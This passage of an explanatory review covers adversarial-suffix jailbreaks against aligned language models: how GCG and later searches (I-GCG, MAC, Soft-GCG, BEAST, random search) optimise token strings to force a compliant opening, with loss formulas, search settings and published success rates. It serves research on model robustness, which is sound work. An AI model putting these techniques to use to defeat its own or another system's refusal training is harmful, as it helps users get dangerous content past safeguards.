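# Adversarial token strings against aligned language models, and whether larger models resist them better

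## What is an adversarial suffix, and what does it attack?

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text added to the end of a request to make a language model answer it when the model has been trained to refuse. The string usually looks like a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and scraps of code. It is usually found by a computer search that swaps pieces in and out and keeps the swaps that make a refusal less likely. The attack became widely known in July 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a search that reliably produced such strings in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Language models have since grown much larger. Whether size itself makes them harder to fool is a separate question from whether developers now train them better, or how much computing power an attacker is willing to use.

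### Tokens, templates and refusals

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ that this token comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole phrase of $H$ tokens is therefore a product, one factor per step:

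$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Suppose "Sure" has probability 0.5 as the first token, a comma has probability 0.9 after "Sure", and "here" has probability 0.8 after "Sure,". The reply then opens with "Sure, here" 36% of the time.

A chatbot also works by continuing a single sequence of tokens, as explained in *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A chat template turns the separate messages of a conversation into that sequence. It inserts control tokens that mark who is speaking and where a message begins or ends, often puts the developer's instructions (the system prompt) at the front, and in many models finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Formats differ even between closely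 related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers. Gemma 2's template has no slot for a system prompt, according to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026).

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes how the template limits an attacker, who can type anything in the user's message but cannot edit the markers or the earlier conversation. The marker for the assistant's turn always comes between the attacker's tokens and the reply.

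The markers don't fully separate the roles, though, because a model has only learned from examples what they mean, and other cues compete with them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this with probes, which estimate from a model's internal activations what role it assigns to each token. The test text was written in the style of a model's private reasoning. Without markers, it registered as the model's own reasoning at an average of 83%. Markers that explicitly labelled it as coming from the user made almost no difference, with an average of 85%.

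Language models also learn during training to refuse certain requests with an apology, in its later stages. In the standard pipeline described by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a developer first trains a base model to predict the next token on an enormous quantity of internet text, then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of example answers. Next, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Researchers call the resulting model aligned, in the narrow sense that it is helpful and refuses what the developer has ruled out.

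Alignment training doesn't delete what the base model learned. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared the internals of GPT2-medium before and after preference training that made it less toxic. The capabilities from pretraining were "not removed, but rather bypassed", and a simple intervention brought the toxic behaviour back. GPT2-medium is small, and training a model to be less toxic is different from training it to refuse requests, so this study alone doesn't establish the general claim. The success of adversarial suffixes is better evidence. A string of junk tokens contains no instructions, so when a model gives a detailed and correct answer after reading one, the answer must have been in the model already.

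Developers can instead keep the knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered unwanted material from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material, and filtering also made them more resistant to attacks through the prompt. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) actively suppressed a subject during pretraining, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At one billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Attempts to make a finished model unlearn a subject, by contrast, are quickly reversed. Most of the literature on suffixes concerns models whose developers did none of this, so the models still have the knowledge but have been trained to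 refuse requests for it.

### The attack, with bread

Suppose a company sells a kitchen assistant trained to refuse every question about bread. A user asks how to bake a loaf. The model assigns a probability of 0.97 to replies that begin with an apology and 0.0001 to the opening "Sure, here is how to bake a loaf". (All these numbers are invented.) The attacker leaves the request unchanged and adds twenty tokens after it. A program then repeatedly alters those tokens until the probability of the "Sure" opening reaches 0.6.

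The attack aims only to produce that opening, called the target opening. This is enough because, as Carlini and colleagues found, once a model has begun a reply with harmful text, it continues without further help. Zou and colleagues describe the affirmative opening as switching the model into a kind of "mode". In the kitchen example, the recipe follows because it is by far the most likely continuation of a sentence that promises one.

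People were writing jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its restrictions, by hand before automated suffixes existed. NIST classifies these handwritten prompts by the weakness they exploit. Some bring parts of the model's training into conflict, for instance by asking it to play a character who never refuses, or by forbidding it to apologise. Others put the request into a form that safety training probably never covered, such as a cipher or a less common language. These prompts work through the meaning of their words, and a reader can usually see how, whereas a suffix produced by an optimiser need not make sense. The two methods also combine well. When suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of Zou's co-authors spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request, often only slightly, such as by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, and got the model to comply with nearly all of them.

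Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although people often use the terms interchangeably, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained about. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In prompt injection, a third party usually hides instructions in material that the model will read for the user, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. An optimised string could serve either purpose, but the experiments on suffixes and model size mostly concern jailbreaks.

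An attacker's options depend on how much of the model they can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send text and see what comes back. NIST also recognises grey-box attacks, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

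Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that white-box suffix attacks are odd, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away instead. The attacks are still useful for measurement, since an attacker with full access gives the best available estimate of how badly a model can behave on its worst input. The more practical reason to study them is that suffixes can transfer to other models. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco (the source models), then pasted them into commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (the target models), whose weights they had never seen. Success varied widely from system to system.

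A universal suffix is a single string that works on many requests, including ones not used in the search for it. It is more worrying than a suffix that works on only one request, because one person with the skill and hardware to find it can share it with everyone else.

Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that count as successes under a stated rule. Zou and colleagues counted only the exact target string in one set of tests and any reasonable attempt to carry out the request in the other, which sometimes took a human to judge. Suppose 100 requests for a bread recipe each have a suffix attached, and 40 replies begin with "Sure", but ten of those never give a recipe. The ASR is 40% if a judge looks only at the opening and 30% if the judge requires a recipe. Disputes over how to count successes have changed some published conclusions about which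 models are hard to break.

### From pixels to tokens

By 2004, researchers were showing that deliberately altered messages could fool spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradients to construct adversarial inputs for neural networks. Images became the standard case. An attacker changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker chose. Later work found universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and these carried over from one network architecture to another.

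Pixels make this easy because they are very nearly continuous. The gradient shows which way to change each one, and the attacker can make the change as small as necessary. Tokens are harder because they are discrete. A model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, its embedding, and a gradient can point to an ideal embedding, but generally no token has that embedding. The attacker has to switch to an actual token, and its embedding may be so far from the current one that the gradient is no longer a reliable guide. Trying every string is infeasible, since twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 allow more than $10^{89}$ strings.

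Jain and colleagues estimate that the attack of Zou and colleagues takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. It used about 513,000 model evaluations, whereas one to five gradient computations can be enough against an image classifier. *RECAP* (2026) still identifies the discreteness of text as the special difficulty in attacking language models. Text attackers, unlike image attackers, don't have to make their input look innocent, because nobody inspects the prompt.

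Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) had an early success with text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for short sequences that would push a model to a chosen output when attached to any input from a dataset, and used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens. Three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the single word "nobody" made a model label 99.43% of the true entailments as contradictions. The model had learned a shortcut from its training data, where "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradictions.

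In their last experiment, which bears on model size, they optimised a six-token trigger on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and 63% of sampled continuations contained explicitly racist statements. The same trigger produced such statements in 58% of continuations from the 345-million-parameter version, which wrote more fluent prose. The larger model was therefore only slightly less vulnerable, even though the trigger had not been optimised on it. But the experiment covered only one trigger and two small models, and GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse anything, so the trigger had no safeguard to break.

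By June 2023, models had safeguards that at first seemed to work. Carlini and colleagues used two existing search methods to find up to thirty tokens that, when placed inside a user's message, would make a model emit a few toxic words. With the tokens placed after the user's question, the stronger method, ARCA, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, a model without alignment training. It succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful output.

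The researchers suspected that the attacks failed on Vicuna because they were weak, not because the model was well aligned. To check, they used brute force on GPT-2 to build test problems that each had a known solution, a short string that would make the model produce a particular, very rare token. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The other attack, GBDA, solved fewer than 10% in both settings. Since both attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure to find any in Vicuna is little evidence that none exist.

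Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images. These models convert an image into embeddings and feed them to the language model alongside the text, so an attacker can adjust the input continuously, which text doesn't allow. The attack made every model they tried produce the chosen toxic output, with a success rate of 100%. Inputs that defeat the training therefore existed, but it was still unknown whether any could be written in ordinary tokens. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find some. Zou and colleagues published such a search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the following month.

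### Two meanings of "larger"

In the question of whether larger models resist these strings better, "larger" can refer to parameter count, as with the two versions of GPT-2, or to general capability, as when a newer, stronger model is compared with an older, weaker one. Testing the effect of parameter count requires models that share their data and training recipe and differ only in size. Capability tends to rise with parameter count, but it also rises with better data, longer training and more computation when answering. Developers also usually revise their safety training between releases.

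Zou and colleagues found that one of their suffixes worked on 37.6% of requests to an early Claude model, claude-instant-1, and on 1.8% of requests to Claude 2, a more capable model. Anthropic hasn't published a parameter count for either model, and the two also differ in training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size made a difference.

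## How does a computer find such a string?

GCG, the search that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023, begins with a placeholder suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and improves it one token at a time. At each step, it estimates which replacements are likely to help, tests a few hundred on the model and keeps the best. Most of the techniques had already been published, and Zou and colleagues credit their success to how they combined them.

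### The target opening

The attacker first has to choose what the model should write. Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete answer to the request, for two reasons. A request can be answered in many ways, and the model may be unlikely to produce the answer the attacker writes down. A complete answer also fits only one request, so it doesn't work as a target when searching for a universal suffix. Carlini and colleagues had also given a practical reason. To judge a whole reply, a program must generate it token by token and then trace the gradient back through every step. Scoring a fixed opening takes only a single pass through the model.

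The target opening can also be too short. If it were just "Sure", the search could find a suffix that means something like "Never mind, tell me a joke", which makes "Sure" likely but cancels the original request. Zou and colleagues therefore made the target repeat the request, as in "Sure, here is how to bake a loaf". Asking for such an opening in plain English has little effect. In their tests, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of harmful requests without an instruction to start with "Sure, here's", and 13.1% with it.

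The opening of a reply had so much influence at the time because models could not switch to refusing once they had started to comply, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). This was probably because fine-tuning had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Further into a reply, a safety-trained model's predictions become much like its base model's.

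### The loss

The search needs a single number to reduce, and GCG uses the negative logarithm of the probability of the target opening. Let $x_{1:n}$ be everything the model reads, including the template and the suffix, and let $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ be a target opening of $H$ tokens. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n}, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

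The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, with one term for each target token. The program may change only the tokens of the suffix.

As an example with invented numbers, a model might give the three tokens of the harmless target "Sure, here" (the comma counts as a token) probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The whole opening then has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the loss is −ln 0.045, or about 3.10. The first token contributes 2.30 of that, because a model that is about to refuse rarely starts with "Sure". If the program replaces one token of the suffix and the probabilities become 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the probability of the opening rises to 0.216 and the loss falls to about 1.53. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin with the target.

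Two suffixes with the same loss can still behave differently when the software always picks the most likely token, as it does in many experiments. If "Sure" has probability 0.4 and "I" has 0.5, the reply starts with "I" and the target opening never appears. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 also multiply to 0.216, so the loss is again 1.53, but every target token is now the most likely one and the opening appears every time.

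### Estimating 640,000 swaps at once

A suffix of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single-token swaps. A program could find the best swap by running the model on every one, but it would have to repeat the search after each change, so 500 steps would take 320 million runs. GCG uses gradients to avoid most of these runs.

The technique goes back to *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a news classifier that read text one character at a time. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved a story about a South African township's centenary from World news (57% confidence) to Science and Technology (95%). To find such edits, *HotFlip* represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one in the slot for that character. Replacing a character moves the one to a different slot. The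 gradient has an entry for each slot, which estimates how the loss would change if the number in that slot increased. The estimate for a swap is therefore the new character's entry minus the old character's. One forward pass and one backward pass give the estimates for all possible swaps, whereas testing each swap directly would take a separate run.

The same method works for tokens. A model normally looks up each token's embedding in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. But multiplying the one-hot vector by the table gives the same embedding, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain, and multiplication does have a gradient. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, write out the resulting estimate. If $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, then swapping the current token $x_i$ for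 $v$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_i \cdot (E_v - E_{x_i})$$

The current token's term is the same for every candidate at that position, so the program can rank candidates by $g_i \cdot E_v$ alone.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that embeddings have only two components. The current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.8, −0.4). Moving to a token at (0, 1) should change the loss by 0.8 × (−1) + (−0.4) × 1 = −1.2. Moving to a token at (0.5, 0) should change it by only −0.4, so the program ranks the first token higher. But the first token is almost three times as far from the current token as the second, so its estimate is less reliable.

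*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies this as a general flaw in GCG's ranking, since a token can score well because it is far away, even if it lies in a poor direction. Li and colleagues compared the predicted order of the tokens GCG would shortlist with the order of their true effects, and found an agreement of 0.044, where 1 is perfect. Penalising distant tokens raised it to 0.285, which supports the explanation. The test covers only shortlisted tokens, so although their order is almost meaningless, the shortlist could still be much better than a random selection from the vocabulary.

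### One step of the search

GCG uses the gradient only for a rough selection, then runs the model to find out what the swaps actually do. With the published settings, a step goes as follows:

1. The program runs the model on the current suffix and computes the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which should lower the loss most. This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
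3. It draws 512 swaps at random, each time choosing a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on the 512 altered suffixes, computes the true loss of each and keeps the suffix with the lowest.

The program repeats this 500 times. It tests 0.08% of the 640,000 possible swaps at each step, or 256,000 candidates altogether. Testing each candidate on two models, and computing one gradient per step on each model, gives the 513,000 evaluations that Jain and colleagues counted. The "coordinates" in the method's name are the positions in the suffix, and the search is "greedy" because it takes the best swap it tested at each step without looking ahead.

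In the published pseudocode, the program compares the 512 candidates only with one another. If they are all worse than the current suffix, the best of them still replaces it and the loss goes up. This may help the search get out of a dead end, but it is also a good reason to save the best suffix found along the way.

The search can still work when the gradient is quite wrong, because it tests every candidate exactly. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this. Its method skips the backward pass and instead uses a simple linear formula to predict an approximate gradient from the model's forward pass. It keeps GCG's loss and tests candidates the same way.

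GCG may not find the best suffix, or any suffix that works. It can get stuck when no single swap helps, even though changing two tokens together would. Cardoso and colleagues used GCG for a related task, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Success depended heavily on the starting text, and prompts optimised in parallel often finished with very different losses. If GCG fails to find a suffix, that is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, as Carlini and colleagues had already shown for older attacks.

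### The difference from AutoPrompt

GCG's closest relative, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), came three years earlier and used gradient search for a harmless purpose, to find out what language models learn in pretraining. It searched for words to add to a sentence from a film review so that the word a model then filled in for a blank would show whether the sentence was positive or negative. The best sequence for the model RoBERTa was the nonsensical "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt the researchers wrote.

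AutoPrompt also uses the gradient to shortlist tokens and then tests them exactly, but it first picks one position and considers replacements only there. GCG draws its candidates from all positions, about 26 per position when it tests 512. Zou and colleagues call this change "seemingly minor" and report that it made a surprisingly large difference for the same number of model runs. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that the position AutoPrompt picks may have no good replacement, which wastes the step. Also, a single shortlist of 256 tokens can't supply 512 different swaps, so AutoPrompt couldn't make full use of the 512 tests it was allowed.

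### Many requests and several models

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues attach the same suffix to several requests, each with its own target opening, and add up the losses. The best swap is the one that lowers this total the most. The program also adds up the gradients, after limiting the size of each so that no single request dominates. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all of them from the start. With 25 requests, testing 512 swaps takes 12,800 runs of the model.

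The sum can include losses from more than one model. This is simple if the models share a vocabulary, as the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna do, because each gradient entry then refers to the same token in each model. Zou and colleagues used several models to make their suffixes more likely to transfer to other models.

A suffix can also be partly universal without being optimised for that. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined over 1,000 suffixes, each of which GCG had optimised for a single request on Gemma 2. Most of them worked on more than 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

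### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues built a two-part benchmark, AdvBench, to measure GCG. The first part contains 500 harmful strings, each 3 to 44 tokens long, which the model must reproduce exactly. The second contains 500 harmful instructions, called behaviours, which the model need only make a reasonable attempt to follow. The researchers wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand and had an uncensored language model generate more from these examples. AdvBench has since grown to 574 strings and 520 behaviours, according to the survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), so later studies often give different totals.

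AdvBench is also repetitive. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) reports that 24 of the 500 entries cover a single subject. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others, so the 500 entries amount to fewer than 500 independent tests.

The main experiments used only part of the benchmark. Zou and colleagues optimised a separate attack for each of the first 100 strings and the first 100 behaviours. They optimised the universal suffix on 25 behaviours and tested it on 100 others. They attacked two open models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and compared GCG with AutoPrompt and two methods that handle the discreteness of text in other ways.

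One of these, PEZ, comes from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), which used it to find prompts for image generators, among other things. PEZ adjusts embeddings continuously. At each step it finds the real tokens nearest to the current embeddings, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to update the continuous embeddings. At the end it outputs the nearest real tokens. The other method, GBDA, comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021). GBDA gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position, uses gradients to improve those probabilities, and finally draws tokens from them. It had cut the accuracy of text classifiers to below 10% in almost every test.

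The success rates of Zou and colleagues, in per cent, were:

| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna | Exact strings, Llama-2 | One behaviour at a time, Vicuna | One behaviour at a time, Llama-2 | Universal suffix on new behaviours, Vicuna | Universal suffix on new behaviours, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 95 | 45 | 98 | 35 |
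| GCG | 88 | 57 | 99 | 56 | 98 | 84 |

PEZ and GBDA almost always failed, even though Zou and colleagues ran 16 parallel attempts per item with each method and kept the best. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG when any compliant answer counted as a success. GCG did better on the harder tasks of producing exact strings and attacking Llama-2. The exact-string results compare the search methods most cleanly, because nobody has to judge whether a reply complied.

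Against Llama-2, GCG succeeded 56% of the time when it optimised a separate suffix for each behaviour, but a single universal suffix worked on 84% of behaviours not used in the search. Separate suffixes should do at least as well, because each search could in principle have found the universal suffix too. The two sets of behaviours were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the separate searches failed even though a working suffix existed. If so, the 56% reflects the limits of the search more than the model's resistance.

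The two models both have about seven billion parameters, yet the same attack with the same settings extracted 88% of the exact strings from one and 57% from the other. Parameter count can't explain that difference. Safety training is an obvious possible explanation, but the models also started from different base models, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

Zou and colleagues wondered why nobody had managed this earlier with similar methods. They suspect that researchers were concentrating on classifiers, where an attack is only interesting if the altered text keeps its meaning. An attacker trying to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't have this restriction, which can be severe. When Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped whole words in film reviews under rules designed to preserve the meaning, they could fool the classifier on only 41 examples, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

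### Compliant openings, useless answers

If the kitchen assistant writes "Sure, here is how to bake a loaf" and then tells the user to go to a bakery, the search has reached its target but the attacker still has no recipe. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case. GCG found a suffix that made Gemma 1.1 7B begin with the target opening more than 60% of the time, but the model completed the reply harmlessly. The paper calls the objective "inconsistent" because a better score may not mean a more successful attack, and even the suffix with the lowest possible loss may produce nothing harmful.

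In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by running 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelling the replies by hand. A reply counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. By that standard, roughly 90% of the attacks failed on every model. Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused and instead gave answers that were incomplete or unfaithful to the request, sometimes sarcastically. Attacks that reached a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more of these incomplete or unfaithful answers, and their failure rate stayed above 80%.

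A weak search can't explain this result. When Zhu and colleagues wrote the target opening directly into the model's reply, which has the same effect as a loss of zero, the refusals disappeared but the success rate didn't improve much. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained newer models to correct themselves after such an opening, which earlier models couldn't do.

Zhu and colleagues' 90% failure rate for Llama-2 isn't directly comparable to the 56% and 84% success rates from 2023. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, while Zhu and colleagues required a complete and usable answer and selected 50 highly harmful requests from AdvBench. Both choices would lower the success rate, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. The standard clearly matters on newer models such as Gemma-2, for which existing automatic judges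 reported success rates of up to nearly 40% while hand labels gave 10%.

A fixed opening can also make a vulnerable model look secure. Llama-3 often starts its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so GCG has to force an unnatural first word. When Zhu and colleagues replaced "Sure, here" with "Here" in the target, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often. When they selected openings to suit the model, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. Geisler and colleagues roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B by optimising for replies that a judge rated as harmful instead of for a fixed opening. Neither experiment changed the model, so the original low success rates were due to a badly chosen target and greatly overstated the model's robustness.

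## How have the search methods improved since 2023?

GCG changes one token per step, needs the model's gradients, and targets a fixed opening for the model's reply. Later methods loosen or drop each of these restrictions. *Claudini* (2026), which ran many of them side by side, lists 33 methods, most of them newer than GCG. Some choose token swaps better, some replace tokens with adjustable mixtures, and some don't use gradients. Others train a model to write suffixes or change the goal of the search.

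### Choosing better swaps

*Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces I-GCG, which can change several tokens per step. It tests single swaps as GCG does and ranks them by their true loss. It then combines the best swaps into new candidates. The first contains only the best swap, the second adds the runner-up, and so on. If the suffix is A B C D and the two best swaps put X in second place and Y in fourth, the program also tests A X C Y. It keeps the combined candidate with the lowest loss. On one request, I-GCG took about 400 steps, compared with about 2,000 for GCG. It only partly helps with swaps that work together but not alone, because each swap must still rank well by itself before the program combines it with others.

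Jia and colleagues made two other changes. They first found a suffix for an easy request, then used it in place of a row of exclamation marks to start the search on harder ones. They also wrote a longer target opening, which is harder to produce but more likely to lead to a real answer. They tested each change separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 50 requests from AdvBench:

| Version | Success rate | Average steps |
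|---|---|---|
| GCG | 54% | 510 |
| Longer target opening only | 82% | 955 |
| Several tokens per step only | 72% | 418 |
| Start from an earlier suffix only | 68% | 64 |
| All three | 100% | 55 |

Nearly all of the reduction in steps came from starting the search with an existing suffix, though someone has to find that suffix first. The longer target opening raised the success rate the most but nearly doubled the number of steps.

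Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, changed how the search uses its gradients. GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the old one. Their method, MAC, shortlists tokens using a running average:

$$\bar{g}_t = \mu\,\bar{g}_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the new gradient and $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. A token that looks promising at many steps is more likely to stay on the shortlist than one that looks promising once by accident. This should matter most for universal suffixes, because MAC works through the requests one at a time and the gradient can change sharply from one request to the next.

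The results suggest that momentum helps. In runs of 20 steps on Vicuna-7B, it raised the success rate on single requests from 75.0% to at most 76.6%, and the average success rate of universal suffixes from 38.1% to 48.6%. Chance could explain much of the larger gain, because both averages come from only five runs, with standard deviations of about 9 and 15 percentage points. Zhang and Wei also counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

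Shortening the suffix also saves computation. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) gives each position in the suffix an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the embedding of the token there. The loss includes a penalty that grows with the average weight, so a weight shrinks unless its token helps produce the target opening. The program deletes tokens with very low weights and restores them if the loss goes up.

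The pruning method removed surprisingly few tokens. Across three models, it cut an average of 4.1% of a 20-token GCG suffix, which is less than one token, and 7.5% of a 30-token suffix. At most, it cut 30 tokens to 18. The attacks took about 17% less time and succeeded about as often as before. Punctuation and function words tended to get the lowest weights. Most of the tokens in these suffixes contribute to the attack, even though the suffixes look like junk.

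### Mixing tokens, then separating them

GCG is slow because it tests hundreds of candidate swaps to make one change. Continuous methods adjust every position at once by letting the suffix contain blends of tokens during the search. Replacing each blend with a real token at the end is difficult, because the best blend may lie between several tokens, none of which works by itself. PEZ and GBDA, which almost always failed in the tests of Zou and colleagues, both faced this problem.

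A recent attempt to solve it is Soft-GCG, which Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) describe in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. At each position $i$, the program keeps a score $\phi_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives the model the weighted average of the token embeddings $E_v$:

$$w_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\phi_{i,v} + \eta_{i,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big((\phi_{i,u} + \eta_{i,u})/\tau\big)}, \qquad \tilde{e}_i = \sum_{v} w_{i,v}\,E_v$$

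The formula for the weights is called a softmax. The random noise $\eta$ helps the search avoid settling too early on a poor suffix. Because the formula is smooth, the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust all the scores at once.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose, for illustration, that the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no noise. At a temperature of 1, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model reads a mixture. At 0.2, the first token has 99.3% of the weight. Soft-GCG starts with a high temperature, which lets the search move freely among mixtures, and lowers it gradually. By the end, each mixture is almost a single token, so replacing it with its highest-scoring token changes little.

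On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes and GCG took 81 minutes on the same hardware, which Cakar and colleagues report as a 33-fold speedup. Soft-GCG also had a higher success rate, and finishing its search with some ordinary GCG steps brought no benefit.

The speedup is more convincing than the success rate. For the long runs, Cakar and colleagues produced only one suffix per configuration and judged success by looking for refusal phrases. This check proved unreliable in another experiment in the same paper, also on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It counted 39% of replies as successes with no suffix and 76% with a GCG suffix, but two AI judges found no harmful replies in either case.

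### Searching without gradients

*Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fast attack called BEAST. It writes the suffix from left to right, drawing each new token from the model's own predictions of what comes next. It uses beam search, which keeps several partial suffixes at once instead of just one. With a beam of four, the program might try four continuations of each partial suffix, measure the loss of all 16 and keep the four with the lowest loss. It repeats this until the suffix is long enough.

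Cardoso and colleagues point out that in BEAST, a single run of the model both scores a candidate and provides the probabilities for choosing the next token. BEAST doesn't need to compute gradients, but it can't change an earlier token, which GCG can do at any step.

BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests to Vicuna-7B with one minute per request on a single graphics processor, while the best competing method managed 46% in the same time. BEAST's rate was 66% after ten seconds and 98% after 2.65 minutes. Sadasivan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of five replies contained no refusal phrase. Human reviewers who checked 50 of the attacks from the slowest setting found a similar success rate of 96%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has about as many parameters as Vicuna-7B, BEAST reached only 9% in one minute and 12% in two.

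*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses an even simpler search. It changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if it makes "Sure" more likely as the first word of the reply. The search needs only that one probability, so it can attack a commercial model whose weights are secret, as long as the company's interface provides token probabilities. OpenAI's interface provided them for GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to use other attacks on Claude because Anthropic's interface didn't provide them.

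They reported a 100% success rate on 50 requests against many models, including GPT-4o and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, with GPT-4 as the judge. These results didn't come from random search alone, because they combined the suffix with a long handwritten prompt that reached 100% by itself on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the Llama models, success depended mainly on starting from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request, the same idea that Jia and colleagues were developing at about the same time.

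### Training a model to write suffixes

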